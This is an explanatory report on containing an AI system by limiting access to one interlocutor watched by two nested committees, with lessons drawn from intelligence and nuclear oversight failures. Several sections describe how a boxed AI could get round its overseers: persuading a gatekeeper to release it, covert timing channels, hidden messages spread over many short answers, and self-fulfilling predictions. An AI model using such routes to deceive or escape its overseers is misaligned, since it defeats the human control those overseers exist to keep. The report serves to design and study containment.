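# Containing an AI by restricting access to one authorised interlocutor under layered committees, and who oversees the overseers

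## What the arrangement is and where the idea came from

AI containment (the older nickname is "boxing") means limiting what an artificial intelligence system can affect by controlling its connections to the world, regardless of its goals. A developer has reason to want it after building a system that may be very capable and that nobody can vouch is safe. Leaving the system switched off doesn't help much, because the developer has to run it to use it or to find out whether it is safe. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) pointed out in *The AGI Containment Problem* that a test to show whether testing is safe may itself be unsafe. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can do the whole range of intellectual work that people do.)

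One way to contain an AI is to let a single authorised person exchange messages with it, have a committee watch that person, and have a second committee watch the first committee. A developer would set this up because it doesn't trust the AI, but appointing more overseers doesn't settle whether it can trust the people involved.

### What a developer can limit

A developer can limit which networks, files, tools and machinery an AI system's outputs can reach. It can also limit who can reach the system, and it can try to shape the goals that the system's behaviour serves, which is the subject of alignment research. Containment covers the first two but not the third. Access restriction is the part of containment that limits who may communicate with the system and by what route. The one permitted route for messages in and out is the channel, and the person authorised to use it is the interlocutor.

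A system can easily have one of these limits without the others. A system with no network connection that chats with ten thousand customers can still affect the world through each of them, since people act on what they read. A system with one user and an open internet connection is hardly contained at all. Sealing a system perfectly would not improve its goals, which might be terrible.

Babcock and his co-authors require a container to block unintended inputs and outputs, keep log files beyond the system's control, halt the system when a runtime check fails, let researchers repeat a run exactly, restore the hardware to a clean state afterwards and keep separate experiments from signalling to each other. Unplugging the network cable meets only some of these requirements. The container also enforces a policy on who the system may communicate with and through what media, but the developers have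 to write that policy. Interlocutors and committees are part of the policy, but they still depend on the technical controls, because a committee can't rely on transcripts that the system or the interlocutor can alter.

### The model case

In the version of the arrangement used throughout this report, a single interlocutor talks to one AI system. A first committee watches the sessions, and a second committee watches the first. The developer's board appoints the interlocutor and both committees.

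| | What they see | What they can do | Who appoints them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interlocutor | The live session, as a participant | Ask questions within agreed limits; end the session | The board |
| First committee | The live session and the full transcript | Stop the session; release an answer or hold it back; suspend the interlocutor | The board |
| Second committee | A summary of each session and a record of the first committee's decisions; any full transcript on request | Question the first committee; halt all sessions; suspend a member of the first committee | The board |
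| Board | Summaries from the second committee | Dismiss anyone; end the programme | The developer's owners, or whoever its charter names |

Suppose the developer wants the system's help in finding a flaw in some software. The interlocutor types the question while the first committee watches on a screen elsewhere. The system replies and the session ends. The first committee then reviews the transcript and decides whether to release the reply to the engineers. It also writes a summary for the second committee, which occasionally reads the full transcript to check that the summary was fair. The board later receives a report of a few pages on the session and its review.

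The interlocutor can talk to the system but can't release its answers or the system itself. The first committee can release an answer but can't type to the system, so the system can't converse with the people who decide, although they do read its words. The second committee mostly reads prose that other humans wrote. This shields it from the system but makes it dependent on what the first committee chose to write down, which is why its right to call for any transcript matters so much. The board receives the least information, although it has the most power.

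A developer could change any of these assignments. For example, it could show the first committee transcripts an hour after the session instead of letting it watch live. This would reduce the system's influence on the committee, but the committee could no longer stop a session in time. Most of the design choices involve a similar tradeoff between limiting exposure to the system and knowing what happened.

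An overseer is any person or body charged with watching another and reporting or stopping misconduct (economists say "monitor"), and a tier is one level of overseers in a chain where each level watches the one below. In the model case, the two committees are nested, meaning that the second checks whether the first did its job. Parallel committees would both watch the interlocutor for rule-breaking. A parallel committee examines the session independently and may notice what the other missed. A nested committee can notice that the committee below it has grown lazy or dishonest, but if it sees only what that committee passes up, it will miss whatever that committee left out. The second committee also acts as a parallel one whenever it opens a transcript for itself.

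Proposals for boxing an AI have tended to combine parallel and nested oversight. Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, collected more than fifty containment measures and modelled the whole on the layered defences of nuclear power plants. To guard against manipulation of the staff, he proposed parallel oversight, in which no single human has authority to let the system out and a group discusses any communication with it, much as a reactor has several operators. He also proposed nested oversight, with a higher-level controller over each operator, as ground control supervises pilots. He added delays between a message and any action on it, written codes for everything operators do, and a narrow AI that monitors the operators. Turchin presented boxing as an auxiliary defence for systems short of superintelligence, and put the chance that a boxing system stops a malevolent AI at roughly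 10 per cent. His proposal relies heavily on analogies with reactors and airliners, but engineers can learn how much a second operator helps from the long accident records of those systems, and no such record exists for boxed AIs.

### From confined programs to boxed AI

The problem is older than worries about AI. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program, the "service", on private data. The service might do its job badly, which the customer could see from wrong outputs, or it might leak the data to the program's owner, which the customer generally wouldn't notice. Lampson called preventing such a leak the confinement problem.

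Total isolation, in which a confined program calls no other program, would solve the problem. Lampson thought this quite impractical, because programs need the supervisor, the part of the computer system that hands out files, memory and processor time. So he weakened the rule to let a confined program call another program if the customer either trusts that program or confines it too. The supervisor is the one program nobody can confine, so the customer has to trust it.

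Lampson then sorted the escape paths into three kinds. Storage channels hold data that an outside program can read later. Legitimate channels carry information the service's owner has to receive, such as the bill. Covert channels were never meant for communication, such as the service's effect on how busy the machine is. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method would find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. He still thought a supervisor could be made trustworthy by listing the channels and blocking each one, and he suggested capping how much could leak through those that were impractical to block.

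Lampson's weakened rule applies to people almost unchanged. An interlocutor who hears from the system and then goes home is something like a program that the confined program has called, so the developer must either trust the interlocutor or confine them. The first committee is an attempt to confine the interlocutor, and the second is an attempt to confine the first, but the chain eventually reaches somebody whom nobody confines. This is the much older problem of the regress of guardians. If nobody has tested that person's honesty, attention and competence, they are an unverified overseer. The developer must then trust them as Lampson's customer had to trust the supervisor, but without being able to read the code.

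AI researchers who took up the problem mostly pictured one human at the channel. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place, defines boxing as isolating a powerful AI except for limited communication with its "human liaison". The best-known evidence about how such a liaison might behave comes from a role-playing game over text chat, in which one person plays the AI and another plays a gatekeeper with the power to release it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, played the AI in five games of at least two hours each, against people who had approached him. Justin Corwin played it in 26 games with no time limit, against people he had approached. Both persuaded the gatekeeper to release them in many of their games, but not all.

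This is thin evidence about real systems, because the players were human, the stakes were small, and Yudkowsky has not published his transcripts. It does show that a lone gatekeeper sometimes fails to refuse, even when they know the game and have no other task. Babcock and colleagues inferred that an untrusted system above some level of intelligence shouldn't have two-way conversations at all, and that above a higher level even its logs need careful handling. The inference about logs should worry anyone designing the model case, because its first committee spends its days reading them.

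Philosophers encountered a similar difficulty. The phrase "leakproof singularity", from 2010, describes an ideal in which people create advanced AI inside a virtual world that lets nothing out, study it there, and give it access to the real world only once it has shown itself benign. The ideal cannot be met strictly, because observing the system lets information out, and a system that affected nobody would be useless. The observers can also release the system, so one that understands them well enough can persuade them to do it. To come close to leakproof, the developer would have to keep out information about humans and give up conversation with the system. On this argument, the ideal has some use as a rough guide in the early stages, while systems are not yet far beyond human ability, but almost none after that.

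The model case is not designed to be leakproof, since its interlocutor talks to the system. The same is true of the Oracle AI that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom analysed in 2012, which acts on the world only by answering questions. They reviewed methods of controlling such a system, including limits on its questions and answers, and judged that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous. Their paper did not cover the design of institutions, so it left open who should ask the questions and who should watch that person.

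### The committee enters

A short forum post, its author's first, addressed the institutional side of containing an AI. It begins with government, where executives decide quickly and alone, while legislatures and courts involve many people and take their time over important matters. The author thought that dealing with a boxed AI called for the slower approach. The usual role-play instead relies on a single gatekeeper, and the author found three faults in it. The gatekeeper is close to failure, because one action by one person releases the system. The gatekeeper is also isolated, and has no clear goal that would show when the conversation has wandered.

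The proposed procedure addresses each fault. The interlocutor talks to the system but has no means of releasing it. Afterwards, the interlocutor makes a brief statement to a gatekeeping committee. If the members agree unanimously that the statement concerns only the goal, one of them passes it to the outside. The goal is limited to help with building a more trustworthy AI. A hostile system would have to win over several people it cannot observe, through an intermediary, in a few sentences and with no chance to reply. The author expected that such a system could do little except stall, whereas a cooperative one would have its own reasons to help.

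The author also wanted drugs to impair the long-term memory of the interlocutor and the committee, so that nobody could act on the system's suggestions later. Lampson had similarly required a confined program to be memoryless, meaning that it could keep nothing from one call to the next. This is a simple restriction for a program, but imposing it on people would harm their health, and the author could think of few drugs that would impair memory in this way. Alcohol works fairly well but makes people easier to manipulate.

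The author had other doubts. The research would be only as reliable as the formal framework for checking it. It would also benefit from using several distinct AIs, since a misleading answer from one might contradict the others. The method is slow, and competition or pressure for results could weaken the safeguards. Somebody must also recognise the dangerous system and contain it before the arrangement can begin, and developers run most language models in nearly the opposite way. The author did not have high expectations of the method for superintelligence.

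The design's weakest point, which the post doesn't list, may be that the committee hears only the interlocutor's statement and can't compare it with what the system wrote. This protects the members from the system, but an interlocutor whom the system has already won over could mislead them. The model case gives its first committee the transcript for this reason, even though doing so exposes the members to the system. Requiring unanimity lets any honest member block a release through the proper procedure, but it can't stop a dishonest member from bypassing the procedure, and the post has no second committee to look for such a member.

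### Whether anyone does this

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a system whose human operator is in a position much like the interlocutor's. The system runs on a computer in a sealed room with one operator. It prints text to a screen, and the operator types back text and a reward between 0 and 1. The episode ends when the operator opens the door to leave. The system picks its actions only to maximise reward within the current episode, and it can't affect the outside world until the door opens, by which time it has received all of that episode's reward. So it has nothing to gain from influencing what the operator does outside.

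That argument depends on the system's goals at least as much as on its confinement. Cohen and colleagues said that the human in the loop is not a safety measure; the operator is there to judge work that no program can score. Their design has no committee, and they acknowledged that the algorithm requires far too much computation for anyone to run.

Developers restricted access to AI models several times in 2026, though not to a single interlocutor. In June, OpenAI announced that only customers approved by the Trump administration could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) put their number at roughly 20. Hours later, Anthropic said it could redeploy its Mythos 5 model to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (O'Brien, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit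 new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). At the end of September, Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public and gave only limited access to it (AFP, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

Access for twenty customers is much broader than access for one interlocutor, and the June restrictions also had a different purpose. Officials feared that hackers would use the models to attack computer networks, so the limits were meant to keep the models from them. The single-interlocutor arrangement is for a developer that fears what the system might do to the people who use it. OpenAI also described its restriction as a temporary step towards wider release.

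The question of who may talk to a model inside the company that built it is becoming more pressing. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI fear that some unreleased models are too unsafe to release, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources. If a model is never released, the people who talk to it are mostly the company's own staff, and the main access decision left is which of them may do so and who supervises them. No public account has turned up of a developer that allows only one interlocutor, has a committee oversee that person, and has a second committee oversee the first. This is weak evidence that no developer does so, since a company could run such a scheme without announcing it.

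## What a single authorised interlocutor protects and exposes

Limiting an AI system to one interlocutor removes some risks but makes others depend on that person. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the interlocutor can do alone, how freely the system may answer, and how easily an AI can change a human's mind. The developer decides the first two. Researchers have begun to measure how easily AI changes people's minds, but they have not yet studied anyone in the interlocutor's position.

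### What the restriction protects

The most obvious gain is that the system has fewer people to influence. If it can affect the world only through those who read its words, cutting its interlocutors from several hundred to one removes several hundred chances for something to go wrong. The first committee still reads what the system writes, but the committee's objections never reach it. The developer can also spend months checking and training one person, which would be impractical for a whole research staff.

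Using a single interlocutor also keeps everything the system wrote, and everything anyone wrote to it, in one transcript. With ten users, the system could give each of them a harmless-looking piece of something harmful, and a reviewer who read nine of the ten transcripts might see nothing wrong. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) pointed out that even if every answer on a list from a question-answering Oracle is safe, some pairs of answers may not be. They were worried about two Oracles that each supply half of a dangerous message, but the same thing could happen with one system and two users who later share their answers. A single transcript doesn't make the combinations safe, but it lets the same reviewer see all of them. The record is complete only if the interlocutor has no other way to reach the system and can't edit the logs.

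Having a single interlocutor also makes responsibility clearer. If a forbidden question was asked, there is no dispute about who asked it. The interlocutor also can't assume that someone else has reported a strange reply, as each of five people who had seen it might.

### What rests on one person

A sole interlocutor is a single point of failure. In the model case, this person can't release the system or its answers, which limits the damage they can do. They can still tell outsiders what they have read, ask questions they shouldn't, or argue for the system with the authority of being the only person who has talked to it. They can also fall ill or resign, which would stop the work.

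The developer also depends on this person's judgement in ways that a transcript won't show. The interlocutor decides which replies to follow up. A committee can read every line and find nothing improper, yet miss that the questions have drifted towards whatever the interlocutor finds interesting. A second interlocutor might have asked the same question differently and got a different answer.

Isolation makes errors of judgement harder to correct. When people form an odd idea at work, they usually mention it to a colleague who has seen the same thing. A sole interlocutor has no such colleague, and secrecy probably rules out talking about it at home. The first committee could help, but its members can suspend the interlocutor, so admitting doubts to them might lead to suspension.

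After some months, the interlocutor will also have private knowledge of which phrasings get useful answers and which kinds of reply tend to be wrong, and much of this will be hard to write down. That makes them hard to check or replace, and sole access to a capable system is itself a form of power. The developer could rotate the post, but each new interlocutor would be another person the system could influence.

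A 2022 case at Google involved several of these weaknesses. Blake Lemoine, an engineer, had been testing LaMDA, the company's conversational language model, for discriminatory language, and became convinced through his conversations with it that it was sentient. Google reviewed his claim and told him the evidence didn't support it. He took the matter outside the company, and Google put him on paid leave for breaching confidentiality. He then published a transcript that he and a collaborator had edited together from several sessions, and Google dismissed him the following month.

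LaMDA was a weak system by present standards, and there is no sign that it was trying to win anyone over. Lemoine seems to have acted sincerely. Other people at Google had used the same model without reaching his conclusion, so the case doesn't show that testers usually reach it. Google could weigh his judgement against theirs, which it couldn't have done if he alone had had access.

### Why the power to act alone matters more than the number of people

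Suppose, for illustration, that the system has a 5% chance of winning over any given person during their time in the job, independent of everyone else's chance. With one person, the risk is 5%.

Suppose the developer authorises five people, each with a 95% chance of holding out. If any of them can act alone, the chance that at least one gives way is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If all five must agree, the system has to win over every one of them, and the chance of that is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. If any three of the five must agree, the chance is a little over 1 in 1,000.

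The same five people with the same weaknesses can therefore be more than four times as risky as one person, or far safer, depending on what each can do alone. Each added person raises the risk if they can act alone and lowers it if their consent is required. This is why, in the model case, the interlocutor talks with the AI but the first committee decides whether to release its answers.

Requiring unanimous consent also blocks some harmless answers. If five honest members each mistakenly object to 5% of harmless answers, and their mistakes are independent, the committee will block about 23% of them, by the same calculation. The 5% risk of an interlocutor giving way has to cover their whole time in the job. If it were the risk in each session, a single interlocutor would have about a 64% chance of giving way within twenty sessions.

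The weakest assumption is that the reviewers judge independently. Five people who read the same transcript see the same argument, and an argument that persuades one careful engineer is more likely than average to persuade the next, especially if the developer hired them all for the same background. They also talk to each other, and the last holdout knows that four respected colleagues have agreed.

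Even slight dependence between the five people's mistakes makes the figure of 3 in 10 million far too low. If there is a 1% chance that the system finds an argument that would persuade all five, and each person's total risk is still 5%, the chance of a unanimous mistake rises to about 1%, some 30,000 times higher than before. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several safeguards fail together. When each of the five can act alone, the same dependence slightly lowers the risk, to about 19%, so unanimity is still the safer rule.

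### How well AI systems change people's minds

Nobody has measured the 5% either. Role-play games between two humans have shown only that a determined player can sometimes persuade a lone gatekeeper. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on AI systems. It reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations.

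In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly matched each participant with an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. The conversation typically lasted 14 minutes and six exchanges, after which participants rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders were commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and the researchers instructed them to persuade by supplying information. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary members of an online panel to champion debaters, and most could win cash prizes.

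| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random panel members | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Roughly the top tenth of a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | Chose the issues; 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
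| 43 of the same debaters, in a later experiment | About 8 more hours, studying the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

None of the 275 individual human persuaders in the first two experiments was more persuasive than the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group.

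The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

Two replies to this line of research warn against reading too much into it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argued that getting someone's attention is much harder than persuading them once they are listening. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, went further, arguing that if campaigns and intelligence agencies all have access to superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible outside experiments. He found no evidence that they are. Both are reasonable replies to fears about elections, but they are much less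 reassuring for someone designing a containment scheme, because an interlocutor's job is to pay attention to the system.

It is harder to say how far results on strangers carry over to a trained interlocutor whom a committee is watching. The participants were volunteers with little at stake, and moving someone's view of a policy by 13 points is very different from getting an employee to break a rule they have agreed to keep. Knowledge may help a little, since AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 among the less informed, but this doesn't show how far informed people resisted both. The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up the opinion experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the donation experiment, they could no longer detect any effect after about four and a half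 months.

But an interlocutor returns the next day, not ten months after a single conversation, and it is still unknown whether repeated conversations sustain the persuasive effect or build on it. Knowing that they are talking to an AI may not protect them much, since earlier research found that labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make the messages less persuasive. Participants were also bad at spotting false statements. Their sense that their partner had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

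Professional training doesn't seem to remove the problem. In a study described by MIT Sloan, 72 employees of the consultancy BCG checked a language model's output by challenging it in the conversation, and the model argued harder for its suggestions, even when they were wrong. An interlocutor who doubts an answer should probably end the session and have somebody check it elsewhere instead of debating it with the system.

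Watching the interlocutor probably does more to limit what they can do once persuaded than to stop the system from persuading them. The first committee can end a session that has gone wrong, but it can't see a change of mind that the interlocutor keeps quiet about. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test whether people are harder to persuade when a committee is watching them. Their results are a good reason not to rely on the interlocutor's resistance, but they don't provide a figure to replace the 5%.

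### Narrowing the channel

The developer can also make the system less persuasive by limiting the length and speed of its messages. In one experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' pace, with messages of about 55 words and a delay of about 92 seconds before each. Without these limits, its messages averaged 294 words and it replied in under a second. The limits eliminated its lead over the coached debaters and cut the number of checkable factual claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, this number was a strong predictor of how far opinions moved. The slowed AI was still as persuasive as the best human group, though, so under these limits the interlocutor would still be arguing with something like a champion debater.

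Limiting dialogue should also help. Simon described an earlier experiment with more than 42,000 participants in which conversations shifted opinions by 41% to 52% more than single written messages did. On those figures, removing the back-and-forth would cut the effect by about a third. The board or the first committee could approve a list of narrow questions before each session, forbid long undirected conversation, and end the session when the list runs out. Narrow questions keep the interlocutor on task and make a strange reply easier for the committee to notice. But a capable system may infer a great deal from the questions, so they don't reliably keep it ignorant.

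*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a shorter companion to the 2012 review by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, considers a much tighter limit, under which the system can answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". Each answer carries at most log₂(3) bits, or about 1.58, where a bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. Two hundred answers carry at most about 317 bits, as much as 40 characters of plain computer text. A single 294-word reply in the same form takes up about 14,000 bits. The limit holds only if the system can communicate only through its answers. If it can choose how long to wait before replying, the delay is a covert channel of the kind Lampson described, and the developer has to close it, for instance by releasing every answer after the same interval.

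At that rate, a system would need far longer to build up influence over the interlocutor. But the bits add up with every question, so a system could still spread a hidden message across its answers. More detailed answers speed this up. A probability given to three figures has about a thousand possible values, so it carries nearly 10 bits, although the interlocutor may then need fewer follow-up questions.

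Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only answers shorter than that. Nobody knows what that length is, and the rule also requires a system that pursues only the reward for its current answer. A system with longer-term aims could spread a harmful message over many short answers, each safe on its own. The rule therefore depends on the system's goals, although containment was supposed to work whatever those goals were. The developer could reset the system after every session, which would hinder some long-term plans, but the interlocutor would still remember the earlier answers.

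Narrowing the channel does much less to prevent harm from the content of the answers. Suppose the interlocutor asks whether a software update is safe to install at a power station. A false "yes" carries at most 1.58 bits but could still cause a disaster, because the harm depends on what people do with the answer. A series of plausible answers could also steer a research programme in a bad direction, or make an organisation so reliant on the system that it no longer dares to switch it off.

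Some questions are dangerous because the answer changes the outcome. If an Oracle predicts that a share price will rise, investors may buy the share and make the prediction true. Armstrong and O'Rourke thought the worst questions for a restricted Oracle were those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely, because the Oracle is then choosing what happens. The best questions have answers that stay the same whether or not anybody hears them.

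They also designed a "counterfactual Oracle", which removes the system's motive to influence people instead of narrowing the channel. Usually, the developer shuts the system down without a reward before anyone reads its answer. Occasionally, at random, an automatic process hides the answer from everyone, waits for the true outcome and rewards the system for accuracy. Since the system earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer, it gains nothing by using it to influence people. This again assumes that the reward is the system's only goal.

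The design gives up some accuracy. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies, whose profits changed when a forecast was published. A company that would have made 6 with no forecast made 7.8 after the network publicly predicted 6. The network learned to predict almost perfectly what profits would be if no forecast was published, but it stayed wrong about profits after publication, which are the outcomes its users would experience.

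Checking answers is the other defence against harmful content. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests asking only questions that people could answer themselves with enough time, and testing a random sample of the answers, chosen after the system has replied so that it can't tell which ones will be checked. If a thousand answers chosen this way all proved correct, the developer could be fairly confident that the error rate was below about 0.3%. But a single false answer could still do great harm if it concerned a power station, for example, so the developer would have to check every answer that could have serious consequences.

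All these limits make the system less useful. In the earlier example, the developer wants to find a flaw in some software. If exactly one of 1,000 functions (the small units that make up a program) is faulty, ten yes-or-no questions are enough to find it by halving the candidates each time. The engineers can then inspect that function themselves, so they don't have to trust the system's answer. But they would have to know that there was a single flaw, and they couldn't ask what was wrong or how to repair it, which is probably the help they wanted most.

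## Earlier systems of layered supervision and how they failed

Intelligence services, nuclear forces and germ laboratories let only a few people near the things they guard, and they watch those few. Restricting access reduces the number of people who could steal, sell or mishandle what is inside, but it does nothing about those who still have access, and they know best how the place works. *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002) reported that courts had convicted 80 employees of the US government and its contractors of espionage between 1982 and 1999. Most known American spies had volunteered, usually for money, so keeping outsiders out would not have been enough.

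### Need-to-know compartments

In intelligence work, a security clearance lets someone see secrets up to a certain level. A need to know is a job-related reason to see one particular secret. Agencies enforce the need to know with compartments, groups of secrets that each have their own list of permitted readers. The FBI agent Stefan Pluta explained in *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint, Arrest Warrant and Search Warrants* (2001) that officials grade information as Secret or Top Secret by the damage its disclosure could do, and can add a compartment at any grade. So a person with a Top Secret clearance still can't read what is in a compartment unless its managers give them access.

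A compartment limits how much one traitor can give away, and it provides a list of suspects if something leaks. In late 1986 the FBI learned that Moscow had arrested its two most important sources inside the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, and it set up a six-person team to find out who had betrayed them. According to *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003), by the Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, the FBI had tracked its documents so badly, and ignored the need-to-know principle so widely, that the team couldn't work out which employees had known about the two sources. The team therefore investigated none of them, and in September 1987 it reported no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI, although there was one.

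Compartments also slow down honest people. After the attacks of September 2001, FBI managers lifted restrictions on the bureau's main computer system because the restrictions were hindering the investigation. The change made it much easier for thousands of agents to follow up terrorist leads, as the Los Angeles Times (2002) reported, but it also exposed secret wiretap material to many agents who had no need to see it. The Commission for Review of FBI Security Programs accepted that the decision might make sense operationally, but criticised managers for making it almost without consulting the bureau's security staff.

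Compartments can also keep overseers from sharing information. In the 1990s the FBI and the CIA searched together for a Russian spy, but the FBI didn't keep the CIA informed about cases outside the CIA, including one against an FBI agent. This made it harder for the CIA to notice that the FBI was looking in the wrong place.

### The two-person rule and the screening behind it

The US military's two-person rule requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, and each must know the task well enough to recognise a wrong or unauthorised step by the other. A guard who doesn't understand what the technician is doing can't serve as the second person. The rule makes it hard for one person to do harm, but a pair can still agree to break it, and can also make an honest mistake together.

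The Personnel Reliability Program is meant to reduce these risks by screening everyone whose duties give them access to nuclear weapons or the systems that control them. Security investigators check each candidate's background, and medical staff review their health records. A certifying official, usually the unit's commander, then interviews the candidate and decides whether to certify them. The military traditionally repeated the background investigation about every five years but has been moving to continuous automated checks. Between investigations, supervisors and colleagues must report anything that might affect a person's reliability, as must the person themselves. The commander can suspend someone immediately based on such a report.

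A more senior official reviews decisions to remove people permanently, and inspection teams check the unit's screening files. Most of these inspectors work for the same service as the people they inspect, although a Defense Department agency has observed some inspections. The chain ends with the Secretary of Defense and the President, whom the program doesn't screen.

In the mid-1970s the program covered more than 100,000 people, and commanders removed several thousand of them a year. This is a serious effort to vet overseers, but it is designed to find people whose health, conduct or loyalty makes them a risk. It is much less able to detect a crew that has stopped checking things properly.

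### Six warheads fly to Louisiana

On 30 August 2007, a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles under one wing. Everyone involved thought the missiles were harmless. The Defense Science Board reconstructed the mistake for the Pentagon in its *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008).

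The Air Force was moving missiles to Barksdale after removing their warheads. The missiles travelled on pylons, which are racks of six, and that day's plan named two pylons. Staff at Minot swapped one of them for another whose missiles had parts closer to expiry. They changed the movement plan but not the crews' daily work documents, so the crews collected a pylon that nobody had prepared. All six of its missiles still had their warheads, which four groups should have noticed but did not.

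| Who should have checked | What they could see | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout crew, which opens the storage building | Every missile in the building | Failed to verify the payloads properly |
| Convoy crew, which tows the missiles | The missiles on the trailer | Helped connect the trailer while the first check was still under way, and skipped its own |
| Crew chief, who receives them at the aircraft | The missiles on arrival | Accepted them without verifying the payloads |
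| Aircrew | Both loaded pylons | Inspected only the harmless one |

*The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that an officer in the aircrew was supposed to look at the missiles under both wings but looked under only one.

The four lapses were a common-cause failure, because each group inherited the belief that the missiles were inert and had reason to think somebody else had already checked. That belief may not have been the only cause. The Defense Science Board interviewed other crews and found that some didn't take "verify" on their checklist to mean a physical check.

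The procedures had also weakened over the years. Crews used to mark harmless pylons with placards on several sides and orange cones around them, but at Minot they had come to use only a sheet of paper somewhere on the pylon. The first check should have taken about 45 minutes and been finished before any other work began, but crews had started hitching up the trailer during it to save time. The bomber force had stopped requiring each group to check serial numbers and sign for the weapons, although crews handling warheads for land-based missiles still did both. Each shortcut probably seemed safe to the people who took it, since nothing went wrong.

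Inspectors above the crews missed all of this. A readiness inspection sometimes required a unit to prepare only one aircraft, so inspectors saw a small demonstration rather than the unit's daily routine. Larry Welch, the retired general who led the inquiry, told senators that the scope of inspections had become "too thin", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*. No headquarters above the bomber wing concentrated on the nuclear bomber mission. B-52 crews and weapons handlers typically estimated that they spent between 5% and 20% of their time on nuclear work. Expert panels had warned the Pentagon in 1995, 1998 and 2006 that attention to the nuclear mission was declining, but the warnings had little lasting effect.

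The missiles sat on the ramp at Barksdale for nine hours before a convoy crew came to unload them. The crew had no special reason to expect warheads, but it found them by following the procedure and doing the check that the crews at Minot had skipped. Doing so took no better tools or higher rank than the Minot crews had.

The Defense Science Board recommended bringing back signed handovers, storing nuclear and non-nuclear missiles in separate buildings, and testing units on everything they would have to do in a real alert. The Air Force's civilian head and its top general resigned in June 2008, after this incident and others, and the service later put its bombers and land-based missiles under a single new command. Kristensen's *Defense Science Board* reports that about three and a half years after the flight, the board found progress but recommended fewer inspections of bomber and missile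 units. The Air Force may have overcorrected. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued more generally that adding layers can make a system less safe.

### The spy inside the FBI

Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and worked mostly on catching Soviet spies. He spied for Moscow in 1979–81, 1985–91 and 1999–2001, and received more than $600,000 in cash and diamonds. His information contributed to the execution of at least three people who secretly worked for the United States.

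Hanssen's managers and colleagues were the lowest tier of overseers, and they saw the most. They noticed that he talked about secret matters to people who had no need to know, and at one point they informally tried to keep sensitive material from him. But nobody recorded his security breaches in his personnel or security file. In 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor in Chicago about unexplained cash in Hanssen's home. The supervisor dismissed the concern, partly because no procedure required him to pass it on. Hanssen later spent six years as the FBI's liaison at the State Department, where nobody supervised him or wrote an evaluation of his work.

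The FBI could have monitored Hanssen's finances and computer use, but it barely checked either. In 25 years, it never gave him a lie-detector test or asked him to disclose his finances. (The value of lie-detector tests is disputed, and senior managers had rejected random testing largely for fear of false positives.) It reinvestigated his background once, after 20 years. The investigators had no access to his personnel file or credit reports, and they mainly interviewed people he had named. The FBI's computers recorded thousands of improper searches by Hanssen, including for his own name and address. But the bureau reviewed such records only after an allegation, so he could check whether he was under investigation without his searches triggering one.

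The spy-hunters were another tier, and they investigated the wrong man. They decided early that the traitor worked at the CIA, settled on one officer there, and treated his sometimes odd behaviour as evidence against him. They never opened even a preliminary inquiry into an FBI employee. Several senior managers doubted that the CIA officer was guilty, but they deferred to the people working on the case. The FBI then sent the Justice Department a 70-page report that omitted these doubts. The department's lawyers were the top tier, and they knew only what the FBI told them. According to the department's Office of the Inspector General, they couldn't judge the case properly because the bureau had left out crucial information about weaknesses in its evidence.

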